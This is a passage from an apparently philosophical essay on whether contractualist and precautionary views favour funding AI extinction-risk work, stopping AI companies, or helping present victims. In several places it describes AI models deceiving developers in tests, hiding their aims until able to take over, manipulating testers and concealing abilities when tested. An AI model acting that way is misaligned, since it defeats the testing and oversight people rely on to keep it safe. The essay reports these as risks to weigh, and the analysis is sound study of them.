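The research can look better ex post, when we consider the people who will actually die. Suppose the danger were a disease that each citizen might catch independently of the others. If Arthur treated the patients, about 100 citizens would die. If he funded the research, about 50 citizens and the ten patients would die, which is 40 fewer deaths. Arthur could tell the patients that he was saving 50 other people, though he couldn't say which ones. Curran accepts that this would justify the research.

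But with AI the citizens will either all die or all live, so if Arthur treats the patients he can be almost certain that nobody will die as a result. He can't say that 50 citizens will die, and each citizen's complaint is as weak ex post as it was ex ante. Curran thinks it would be disrespectful to weigh any number of such complaints against a patient's life.

### Sinking together

Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, explains the difference with two cases. In the first, a ship is carrying 1,000 people, and you can lower its probability of sinking by 0.001. In the second, 1,000 people have a disease, and you can give them a medicine that lowers each person's risk of dying by 0.001, independently of the others. Either way, you save one life in expectation, and each person's risk falls by the same amount. But the chance that you save anybody is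 0.1% for the ship and about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) for the disease. Moreno thinks this is a reason to help the sick.

Moreno works with a stricter view than most contractualists hold, which comes from the philosopher John Taurek. Taurek asked for whom it would be worse if five people died instead of one, since each person who dies loses one life and nobody suffers five deaths. On the version Moreno adopts, someone who can save either the one or the five should toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance. She concludes that people who hold this view should focus on the near and medium term. They can still support work on extinction risk if it has a high enough probability of success.

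Dying together does not obviously weaken anybody's claim. A passenger could say that he gains as much from a safer ship as a patient gains from the medicine, and ask why he should count for less because everyone around him would drown too. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, objects that the usual ex post view fails to respect the separateness of persons, and the passenger's question is one way to understand this objection. Francis also rejects the usual ex ante view, because it gives too much priority to victims we can identify in advance. Francis concludes that we should sometimes prevent a small risk to many people rather than certain harm to a few.

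### When the risk is 10%

Curran's probabilities are far lower than estimates such as Hubinger's, which was above 10%. Suppose a philanthropist could either save ten patients or fund research that cuts the risk from 10% to 9% for all eight billion people. The research would now save 80 million lives in expectation. But it would raise each person's chance of survival by only one percentage point, while treatment would raise each patient's by nearly 100 points (or about 90, if we allow for the chance that AI kills her anyway). A strict comparison of individual claims would therefore still favour the patients, and would do so even if there were only one patient.

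Hardly anyone could believe this, and it counts against strict comparison rather than against the research. The train example was convincing because being late is trivial, which a percentage point of risk is not. At Bostrom's figure of 0.07% a year, a healthy 20-year-old would take about 14 years to accumulate that much risk.

Partial aggregation gives a better answer. Most people think that you may refuse a 1% risk of death even if accepting it would save a stranger. We admire people who give a stranger a kidney but don't blame those who don't, although the operation kills far fewer than one donor in a hundred. Donors also face pain and weeks of recovery, but a 1% risk of death would be a much larger sacrifice. So a person's claim to a one-percentage-point lower risk of death can count against a patient's life, and slightly more than 1,000 such claims outweigh the lives of ten patients.

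Curran's conclusion about partial aggregation is therefore plausible in her example but doesn't carry over to this one. She could point out that the research has a 99% chance of making no difference. But a philanthropist who told the patients that he had taken a 1% chance of saving everyone alive would have given them a serious reason for his choice.

However, few funders can cut the risk by a whole point, which creates a new problem for partial aggregation. Suppose there are 1,000 projects, each of which would cut the risk by a thousandth of a point and cost as much as treating ten patients. Each project would save 80,000 lives in expectation. But if people must accept a risk of one in 100,000 to save a stranger, as seems plausible, nobody's claim to any single project is relevant when a patient's life is at stake, so every funder should choose the patients. Together, though, the projects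 would cut the risk by one point, and partial aggregation would rank them above treating all 10,000 patients. If a thousand funders each followed the theory, they would therefore fail to do what it requires of them as a group.

### Objections to Curran's argument

Some critics would change the order of Curran's steps. She discounts each complaint for the improbability of the harm, and only then asks whether it is relevant. If we asked about relevance first, the citizens' complaints would count, because they are about death, just as the patients' are. Discounting the citizens' complaints and adding them up afterwards would give the equivalent of 50 deaths against ten.

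Curran answers that the islander under the flight path could then block the flight, however small the chance of a crash, because nobody's convenience is relevant to a death. A critic could reply that we should judge relevance first only when both sides are at risk of death. But the critic would need a new explanation of relevance. Voorhoeve's depends on what people are permitted to put first, and Harry is not permitted to put his tiny risk ahead of the child's life.

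It may also seem unfair to use such a small initial risk, but Curran replies that the size of the cut matters instead. If the risk were 50% and the research lowered it by five in ten million, each citizen's claim would be about as weak as before, although she allows that people in such danger might deserve some priority for being badly off. She is right, but a larger risk leaves room for larger cuts. Curran expects the cuts to be small because nobody can reliably control the far future. The danger from AI may be much closer, since many people who fear it expect a catastrophe within decades or sooner, and a government could stop a company's training run next month.

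Curran also considers a government that can either protect a city of ten million people from a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing them all, or treat one dying patient. Comparing individual claims favours the patient, but governments surely ought to protect people from volcanoes. Curran defends such protection as part of a long programme, and also points out that many protective methods are reliable when disaster strikes. Earthquake-resistant buildings, for example, reliably save lives in an earthquake. They are unlikely to save anyone in a given year only because earthquakes are rare, and over a long enough period they will almost certainly save somebody.

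This defence doesn't apply well to AI safety research. Nobody knows how well the research works, and extinction can happen only once. If the total risk is 10%, even a perfect programme has a 90% chance of saving nobody. A ban on the largest training runs would be more like the earthquake-resistant building. It would work if governments enforced it, though it might turn out to have been unnecessary.

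Curran admits that her conclusion is uncomfortable. She thinks a plausible theory should not require us to let the man on the track die, and should at least permit us to attend to catastrophic risks. She suspects that no theory can consistently do both. Someone who is more confident that we may attend to catastrophic risks than that we may save the man can therefore treat her argument as a reason to accept more aggregation.

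### Malaria nets and missiles

Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* applies similar reasoning to real charities. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets. Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author start from the idea that we should prevent a few grave harms rather than many trivial ones, and extend it to chances of harm. If Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people have a 1% chance each, they think a contractualist should probably protect Amy, even though protecting her would save half a life in expectation and protecting the others would save two. They argue that bed nets lower some people's risk of death by much more than work on extinction lowers anyone's.

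They concede that this last step could fail for AI. If extinction is likely enough and a donor can lower the probability enough, work on AI risk "clearly beats global poverty work even given contractualism". They doubt that most people should believe this, partly because estimates of the danger vary so much. They also say people commonly assume that efforts to reduce extinction risk might lower it by one in 10,000.

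Several commenters doubted that contractualism would favour even the nets. One imagined that Mary has a rare, fatal disease and that her cure costs $1 billion. The same money would buy about 330 million nets, which might save tens or hundreds of thousands of lives. But if each net has only a 0.3% chance of preventing a death, nobody's claim to a net is nearly as strong as Mary's claim to the cure, so a strict contractualist would have to fund her cure instead of the nets.

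Another commenter, Jakob, imagined two missiles, only one of which we can shoot down. The first will certainly kill Bob, who is alone in a field. The second will certainly kill 1,000 people in large cities, but nobody knows which 1,000. Under ex ante contractualism, we should save Bob, because each city-dweller has only a small chance of dying. Jakob finds this absurd and knows of nobody who accepts it. Fischer calls the problem "bad but not a dealbreaker", since he thinks every moral theory has some horrible implications. He wants people to give contractualism some weight, which he thinks is enough to show that they probably shouldn't spend all their money on preventing extinction.

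To defend the nets, Fischer welcomes another commenter's suggestion that a possible death could be relevant to other deaths, however unlikely it is. Many small chances of preventing a death could then outweigh Mary's near-certain one. But the same reasoning supports AI safety work, because a cut in extinction risk also gives each of eight billion people a small chance of escaping death. Fischer could keep the nets and exclude the safety work only by drawing a line somewhere between 0.3% and one in 10,000. A cut in extinction risk from 10% to 9% would be well above any such line.

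### Why the company has no such excuse

These arguments are all about whom to help. Curran says she is discussing reasons of beneficence, so even if Arthur is right to treat the patients, it doesn't follow that a company may create the risk he declined to reduce.

When the company stops, its investors make less money and its customers wait longer for a product, but usually no patient goes without treatment. A person's objection to a one-percentage-point risk of death is weaker than a dying patient's claim, but much stronger than an investor's. Even a founder who lost billions would still be rich. So the strict comparison that implies a philanthropist should put the patients first also implies that the company should stop. The difficult exception is a patient whom only the company's AI could save in time.

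The company can also do far more about the risk than Arthur can. His research might fail, and at best it removes a small part of the danger. If the company's work adds two percentage points to everyone's risk, it can remove both points just by stopping. (Whether a more reckless rival would take its place is a separate question.)

A company's duty not to gamble with people's lives is part of its duty not to harm them. A driver who has given enough to charity to save ten lives still may not knock down a pedestrian. The pedestrian may have only a weak claim to the driver's money, but the duty not to hit him doesn't depend on that claim. In the same way, someone in Mozambique may have little claim on a Californian philanthropist's research budget but a very strong claim that a Californian company not gamble with her life.

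A commenter on the Rethink Priorities post raised an example of Parfit's that shows how someone can condemn a risk without ranking its reduction first. A man leaves broken glass in the woods, and 20 years later a child steps on it and cuts a foot badly. Any given child was very unlikely to be hurt, so the commenter asked whether a contractualist could see any point in burying the glass. Fischer replied that a contractualist could call it callous to leave the glass there, and could condemn the man in any realistic situation. She could not, however, say that burying the glass should come first when doing so would mean neglecting someone's weighty interests now.

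Fischer's reply did not need to mention callousness, because carrying some bottles home is a trivial burden compared with even a small risk of a badly cut foot. But if a passer-by with a shovel finds the glass while a man is bleeding beside the path, she should help the man first. The person who left the glass may also help him first, as long as he then comes back to clear up the glass, and he certainly may not leave any more of it.

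### What funders should put first

On views that limit aggregation, the people who create extinction risk have a strict duty to stop. Governments have a strong reason to make them stop, and can do so by passing and enforcing laws, which takes little from the hospital budget. Funders and bystanders have a weaker duty to help reduce the risk, and if they can lower it only slightly, they should first help people facing severe harm now.

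This ranking doesn't simply favour the critics, because the people facing the most severe harm are often not victims of AI. A woman rejected by biased hiring software has lost a job, whereas a child with malaria may lose his life. The woman's claim is still stronger than anyone's claim to have their risk of extinction lowered by five in ten million, since most people would much rather have a job than so small a benefit. But few people would accept a 1% chance of death to keep a job. If a funder could lower everyone's risk of extinction by one percentage point, even someone who never adds claims together would put that ahead of fixing the hiring software, but behind saving a dying patient.

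Critics who want the software to come first therefore need more than doubts about aggregation. They could rightly say that the company owes the woman a remedy, but Arthur doesn't owe her one. Even a wrongdoer's debt doesn't always come first. Fischer and his co-author imagine that Bill has smashed Ann's window out of malice and can either repair it or save a stranger, Carl, from a slow and agonising death. They think Bill should save Carl, and that it would be immoral for Ann to insist on the repair. Bill would still owe Ann the repair afterwards.

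### How often the two compete

Many choices are less stark than Arthur's. Moreno notes that a donor can divide money between causes according to the strength of people's claims, although someone choosing a career often cannot divide her time this way. Priorities also change as causes receive money. One reader of the Rethink Priorities post worried that if everyone followed contractualism, nobody would be left to work on climate change. Another replied that AMF can use only so much money, and once everyone who needs a net has one, donors can fund something else.

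Critics worry about attention as well as money. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments testing whether warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, all American except 1,500 Britons in the second. Some participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

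The warnings raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the warnings rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Participants consistently thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than a catastrophe.

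This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not crowd out people's other worries about AI, but it is weaker evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The experiments also took place two years before Coxon's resignation, when the public was hearing much less about extinction.

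In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined politicians' actions and found little sign that concern about existential risk had distracted them from current problems. In 2024, California's governor vetoed the bill on catastrophic harms but signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs remain. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data may help people harmed by AI now but do nothing to prevent a takeover.

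Safety advocates may have practical reasons to campaign about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They found that campaigns centred on extinction had not produced sustained public action, though the alarm of September 2026 may have changed that. Reducing present harms could also lower the risk of extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the damage AI already does to society and politics can worsen other threats to humanity.

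Some policies would serve both causes. If the law required independent tests before a company released a model, the testers could check whether it gives black patients worse advice and whether it deceives its supervisors. Protecting whistleblowers would also help, because an employee who is free to speak can report a discriminatory product as easily as a dangerous one. Swoboda and colleagues recount that in July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that the company's agreements stopped staff from warning the authorities about safety risks. The law could also require companies to report serious accidents of every kind, which would help victims prove their cases and might reveal a dangerous system early.

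Other policies serve only one cause. Limiting the largest training runs does not help the women whom the hiring software turned away, and auditing that software reveals nothing about superintelligence. A regulator with 20 inspectors still has to divide them between the two kinds of company. If inspecting the most advanced developers could lower each person's risk of death by a percentage point, she should send most of them there, even if she never adds different people's claims together. If it could lower that risk by only a few chances in ten million, the women would have the stronger claim to her inspectors' time.

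## How likely the catastrophe has to be

Whether a company may launch an AI, and whether a funder should put safety research first, depends on how likely extinction is. In expected-value terms, even a tiny risk matters when it threatens eight billion lives. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths, so a company would need a very large benefit to outweigh them.

The same risk looks ordinary if we consider one person at a time. By Bostrom's figure of 0.07% a year, a healthy 20-year-old runs a one-in-a-million risk of death about every 12 hours. A contractualist who discounts each person's objection by the probability of harm could therefore let a company impose this risk for a fairly modest benefit to somebody else. She can still forbid imposing it for no reason, since nobody may fire one of Smith's 100,000 revolvers at a sleeping man for fun. But the 20-year-old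 would take about 150 years at that rate to accumulate a 10% risk, and nearly every view would condemn a company that imposed a risk that large just to make money sooner.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023), a paper prompted by the debate about AI, defends the rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we can ignore it. If people who add up deaths ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, they may ignore a chance of killing everyone only when it is below about one in eight quadrillion. People who compare individual claims have no such reason to lower the limit, because each person loses one life whether she dies alone or with everyone else.

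Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, warns that theories that give rights absolute priority may become irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical when a harm is only probable. A right that protects people only from certain death does not cover the risk from AI, while a right against any chance of death forbids even everyday acts such as making toast. A probability threshold avoids both results, but somebody has to decide where to set it and whether it applies to each AI launch separately or to all of them together.

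### Precaution without a probability

Several philosophers have asked when people should act against a disaster whose probability nobody knows. They were mostly thinking of climate change.

Shue (2015), in *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, gives three conditions that together require prompt action. The possible losses must be massive, they must be likely enough, and preventing them must not cost too much. Shue sets no numerical threshold for likelihood, but requires that scientists understand the mechanism that would cause the losses and see the conditions for it accumulating. When all three conditions hold, people should make the disaster as unlikely as they can, until further efforts become too expensive or they find good evidence that the probability is low. Shue stresses that a probability is not small just because it is unknown.

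Extinction clearly meets the first condition, but people dispute whether AI meets the second. Häggström can describe a mechanism in which a machine far more capable than humans pursues goals that conflict with ours. He can also point to signs that the conditions for it are accumulating, such as AI agents that use the internet and laboratory tests in which models deceived their developers. But nobody understands this mechanism as well as physicists understand how carbon dioxide traps heat, which John Tyndall was already investigating in 1861.

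Shue needs such a condition, which he calls the "anti-paranoia requirement", because nobody could take precautions against every imaginable disaster. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster observes that most versions of precaution include some test of plausibility.

People also disagree about how much harm prevention would do. Bostrom thinks that people will die because of delays to superintelligence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls the activists who opposed nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, sure that they were saving the world. He thinks they forced people to burn more fossil fuel by making nuclear power slow and expensive to build. However, a pause in training the largest models would leave people with all the AI they already have, and researchers could keep looking for cures with narrower systems.

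Shue adds that the last chance to prevent a disaster may come long before the disaster. Research published in 2014 found that the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet had already become irreversible, although most of the collapse will probably happen over the next two or three centuries. If an AI could hide its aims until it was able to take over, the last chance to stop it would also pass before it had hurt anyone.

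Stephen Gardiner starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is far too cautious for everyday life, so he borrows conditions from Rawls to limit it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, he would use it only when:

- people cannot know the probabilities, or can know them only very insecurely;
- they care relatively little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees;
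- the other options could have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes they are considering are realistic.

With AI, the condition about gains is as controversial as the one about realism. In Bostrom's simplest model, people can expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence, 1,400 if it goes well and none if it kills them. Maximin forbids the launch because its worst outcome is no more years, which is worse than 40. Minimax regret, which Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke defend as a form of precaution, also needs no probabilities. Under this rule, people choose the option that minimises the most they could regret. Minimax regret favours launching, because people would lose 1,360 years by refusing a launch that would have gone well and only 40 by accepting one that goes badly.

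Gardiner's principle therefore supports the safety advocates' position only if people care relatively little about the extra centuries of life, or if they can get most of them by waiting. If Häggström is right that few people would accept even a 1% risk for the chance to live to 1,000, most people probably meet this condition, though not a patient who will die this year.

Critics have also attacked the principle itself. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that the varied practices of navigators match our intuitions about caution better than Gardiner's single rule. Greg Bognar would replace the rule with expected value, treating outcomes as equally likely when we know nothing about their probabilities. For AI, this would mean assuming a 50% risk of extinction only because nobody knows the actual probability.

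*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) bases precaution on the idea that we should give more attention to worse outcomes, even when we can assign them precise probabilities. Someone who accepts this could be especially careful about a 10% risk of extinction without claiming that the figure is unknowable.

McKinnon, who proposed the crime of postericide, gives two arguments from justice for precaution. In the first, she compares two mistakes a society might make about the climate. It might spend money on precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, or it might do nothing and face a "Methane Nightmare", in which survival becomes very difficult or impossible. Like Rawls, she thinks justice requires making the worst-off group as well off as possible. The second mistake would be far worse for that group, so the society should take precautions even if it cannot estimate the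 odds.

People can dispute whether an unnecessary delay to AI would only waste money. A patient whom the AI would have cured would die because of the delay, and extinction would be no worse for her. But most badly off people are not about to die of something that AI could cure in time, and they would lose far more from extinction than from a delay.

McKinnon's second argument is that no generation should impose conditions on later ones that it could not accept itself and that would make justice impossible. This fits a future in which an AI, or the few people who control it, permanently rule everyone else. It fits extinction less well, because nobody would live in the conditions that followed. McKinnon could answer that extinction would kill children who are already alive, and that nobody could accept being treated that way.

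Simon Caney's argument from rights, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, applies more directly. Caney thinks that if one policy could plausibly lead to serious human rights violations and another would not, we must choose the second, however unlikely the violations are. He adds that the rich get almost all the benefits of taking risks with the climate, while the poor bear much of the danger. The Mozambican farmer could say something similar about AI. On Caney's view, a one-in-a-million risk could be enough to stop a launch, provided it was plausible and waiting violated nobody's rights.

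### The Faust parameter

Someone who thinks that a small risk of extinction is acceptable has to say how small. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that she would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, such as what came before the Big Bang and why there is anything at all. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

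Aaronson explained the following month, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, that this 2% was a limit on the risk he would accept, not his estimate of the danger, as some readers had thought. He then estimated the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, also at about 2%. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured going ahead with extreme caution.

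A Faust parameter is the risk one person would accept, but his willingness to accept it doesn't entitle him to impose it on others. Faust gambled only with his own soul. The farmer may not care what came before the Big Bang, and a healthy 20-year-old takes about 29 years to accumulate a 2% risk of death. She could refuse to take that risk for Aaronson's sake, and his own willingness to take it wouldn't answer her objection.

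Häggström also warns against applying the limit to each new model separately. If 35 releases each carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would have only a 49% chance of surviving them all. To keep the total risk at 2%, the companies would have to limit the risk from each release to about one in 1,700 and agree on how to divide the total among themselves.

This objection doesn't apply to Aaronson if his 2% covers the whole effort to answer humanity's questions, as his definition suggests. The risks from successive releases may also be correlated. If companies train their models in similar ways, one safe release is some evidence that the next will be safe, so the total risk grows more slowly than it would if the risks were independent. This evidence is weak, though, when each model is much more capable than the last.

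Precautionary principles have the same difficulty with repeated risks. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, points out that each decision to release a slightly better AI may add too little risk to call for precaution, while its benefits are significant. A regulator who considers one release at a time may therefore have to allow every release, although she would have to forbid the whole series. The principle does not specify whether she should assess each release or the whole series. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will take the longer view, given how they have dealt with climate change.

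The problem is worse if the danger builds gradually. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh 2024) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until it can no longer recover. Vredenburgh compares the accumulative kind to a financial crisis. Banks can reduce their reserves for decades without much trouble, because a bank that runs short can borrow from the others. A single shock can then bring down the whole system. Similarly, each decision to use AI in a bank or an army may carry no noticeable risk of extinction.

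Contractualists have a reason to consider the whole series of releases, because Scanlon's test applies to principles. If a principle let every company take a 2% risk of extinction with every model, everyone would probably be dead after 35 releases, so almost anyone could reasonably reject it. A rights theorist could likewise ask whether the whole practice of releasing such models is a fair exchange of risks.

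The nuclear test of July 1945, which Häggström compares to the release of GPT-4, was a single gamble of this kind. (He quotes a Manhattan Project report that calls for further work, but it is dated 1946, so it is not direct evidence of what the physicists thought before the test.) The physicists could calculate whether the atmosphere would ignite, and their calculations indicated that it would not. AI developers have no comparable theory of what a superintelligence would do. The physicists' answer also held for later tests of similar bombs, whereas the safe release of one AI model does not show that a more capable one would be safe.

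### What the estimates measure

Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is his personal judgement about the next decade. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger considers the current risks low. These views are consistent because he is worried about more powerful systems that companies have yet to build. But Vredenburgh describes this same situation, in which a regulator might approve every model up to the dangerous one.

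*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different question, which is how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk is to cause a catastrophe within five years. It reports a Delphi study that questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts could see each other's anonymous ratings and reasons and then revise their own. They gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as usual. The highest figure mentioned for the leading risks was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design.

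These alarming figures include catastrophes far short of extinction. A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to something like democracy. A cyberattack that killed nobody would count if it caused losses of more than $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues caution that the percentages summarise what the experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. For extinction itself, they cite an earlier forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of AI causing it this century at roughly 3%.

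| Who made the estimate | What would happen | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Above 10% |
| Forecasting tournament | AI causes human extinction | This century | About 3% |
| Scott Aaronson, 2023 | The AI race plays a central part in human extinction | No date | About 2% |
| Delphi panel, 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause a catastrophe, such as a million deaths | 2030 | 21.5% |

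The period a probability covers matters as much as the percentage. Spread evenly, 3% over the rest of the century is about 0.04% a year, less than a healthy 20-year-old's ordinary risk of dying. Hubinger's figure is at least 1% a year, about 15 times that risk. Someone who compares individual claims could treat the first as one danger among many, but could hardly treat the second that way. Someone who adds up deaths would take both very seriously, since even a 0.04% annual chance of killing eight billion people amounts to more than three million expected deaths a year.

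In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) doubt the reasoning behind such figures. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims", including speculative calculations of when a catastrophe would come. They think such futures can be neither proved nor disproved, and we can judge only how plausible they are. They want people to focus less on the worst possible outcome and more on how companies and institutions use AI now.

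This is a good reason to distrust precise percentages, including Hubinger's, but a weaker reason to ignore the danger, because Shue and Gardiner designed their principles for cases in which we can judge only plausibility. The review also covers only papers found in a September 2024 search. It leaves out blogs, books and commentaries, where Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that much of this debate takes place, so weak arguments in its 81 papers do not show that the best arguments are weak.

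### When the companies are worried too

Outsiders may not know which estimate to believe, but some of the highest come from people who build AI. Häggström notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk at 10–25% in 2023, and that Sam Altman described the worst case that year as "lights out for all of us". The Next Web reports that when Coxon resigned, Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

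Suppose a man fires a gun at a stranger, believing that one of its ten chambers is loaded, when in fact all ten are empty. He has still behaved terribly, because he was willing to take a 10% chance of killing someone. An executive who sincerely puts the risk at 10% and builds the AI for profit is in the same position, even if sceptics are right that the AI could never have killed anyone. Critics such as Jecker suspect companies of raising the alarm because it suits them. If the executives don't believe their own warnings, they are misleading the public about a matter of life and death, though by their own estimate they aren't gambling with lives.

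The executive could give the familiar defence that others would build superintelligence without him, so the risk he adds is not 10%. He then has to explain what the risk would be if his company stopped, and why he expects it to be higher. He also has a strong reason to support a law that would stop everyone.

A company may start to impose the risk well before it launches a product. Häggström points out that a company has to run a model to test it, and a model that is good at manipulating people might manipulate the testers.

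Hiscott and Hendrycks report that the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in the days after Coxon resigned. Their call bears on Shue's condition about the cost of prevention, because executives who call for a slowdown can hardly argue that any delay would cost too much.

But a slowdown might not lower the risk by much. If safety research removed 5% of the remaining risk each year, as in Bostrom's example, a year's delay would lower a 10% risk only to 9.5%.

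### Who has to prove what

If nobody can establish the probability, much depends on who has to produce the evidence. In 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed at Wingspread on a version of precaution that puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a dangerous activity. Häggström applies this to AI, arguing that developers should have to show convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small.

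Aaronson resists this, asking who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electricity and cars on the world, and by what right anyone would now take AI away from the people who use it. Inventors have seldom had to prove beforehand that an invention was safe, and a ban requires governments to use force. But people could make cars safer by learning from early accidents. If the first serious AI accident might kill everyone, it makes sense to ask for evidence of safety beforehand.

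The burden of proof need not be impossible to meet. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that proponents of an activity would have to show that it is safe to some agreed standard, not with absolute certainty. This requirement also encourages them to investigate the dangers, whereas a company that may sell anything not proved dangerous has a reason not to look for them. Alessandra Arcuri suggests sharing the burden, so that those who want to regulate must first offer some evidence of serious danger. AI companies' own leaders and staff have supplied some evidence of this kind.

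It is harder to say how a company could meet its burden of proof. Häggström thinks that present safety tests cannot do it. Testers can try only a small part of what users will do with a model, and people kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A sufficiently capable model might also recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do. If Häggström is right, passing every test would not show that a model is safe, and a strict burden of proof would for now amount to a ban on the most powerful systems.

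Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne put a different burden on sceptics in *AI Survival Stories*, the paper to which Vredenburgh replies. They ask anyone confident that humanity will survive to explain how. They describe four ways, all of which would have to fail for humanity to be destroyed: science never produces extremely powerful AI, humanity bans it, the AI's goals turn out to be compatible with our survival, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

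Someone could be fairly optimistic about each of the four ways and still find the total risk too high. If each has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Each would need about a 62% chance to bring the risk down to Aaronson's 2%, and about 97% to bring it down to one in a million. These figures are not comparable with Hubinger's, because Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years and count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction.

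A sceptic can reply that stories about survival are no more speculative than stories about doom, and that she can doubt one without accepting the other. That is reasonable in a debate about what to believe, but it doesn't justify letting a company put people in danger. A passenger who has no idea whether a taxi can clear a gap in a bridge may still insist that the driver find out before he jumps it, and people whom an AI company would put at risk may insist on the same.

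A serious accident could persuade voters to support a ban, so governments might prefer to wait for one. Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who deliberately left safety rules loose, hoping for such an accident, would be using its victims as a mere means to protect everyone else. Also, nobody can ensure that the accident would be bad enough to cause a ban but not bad enough to end humanity.
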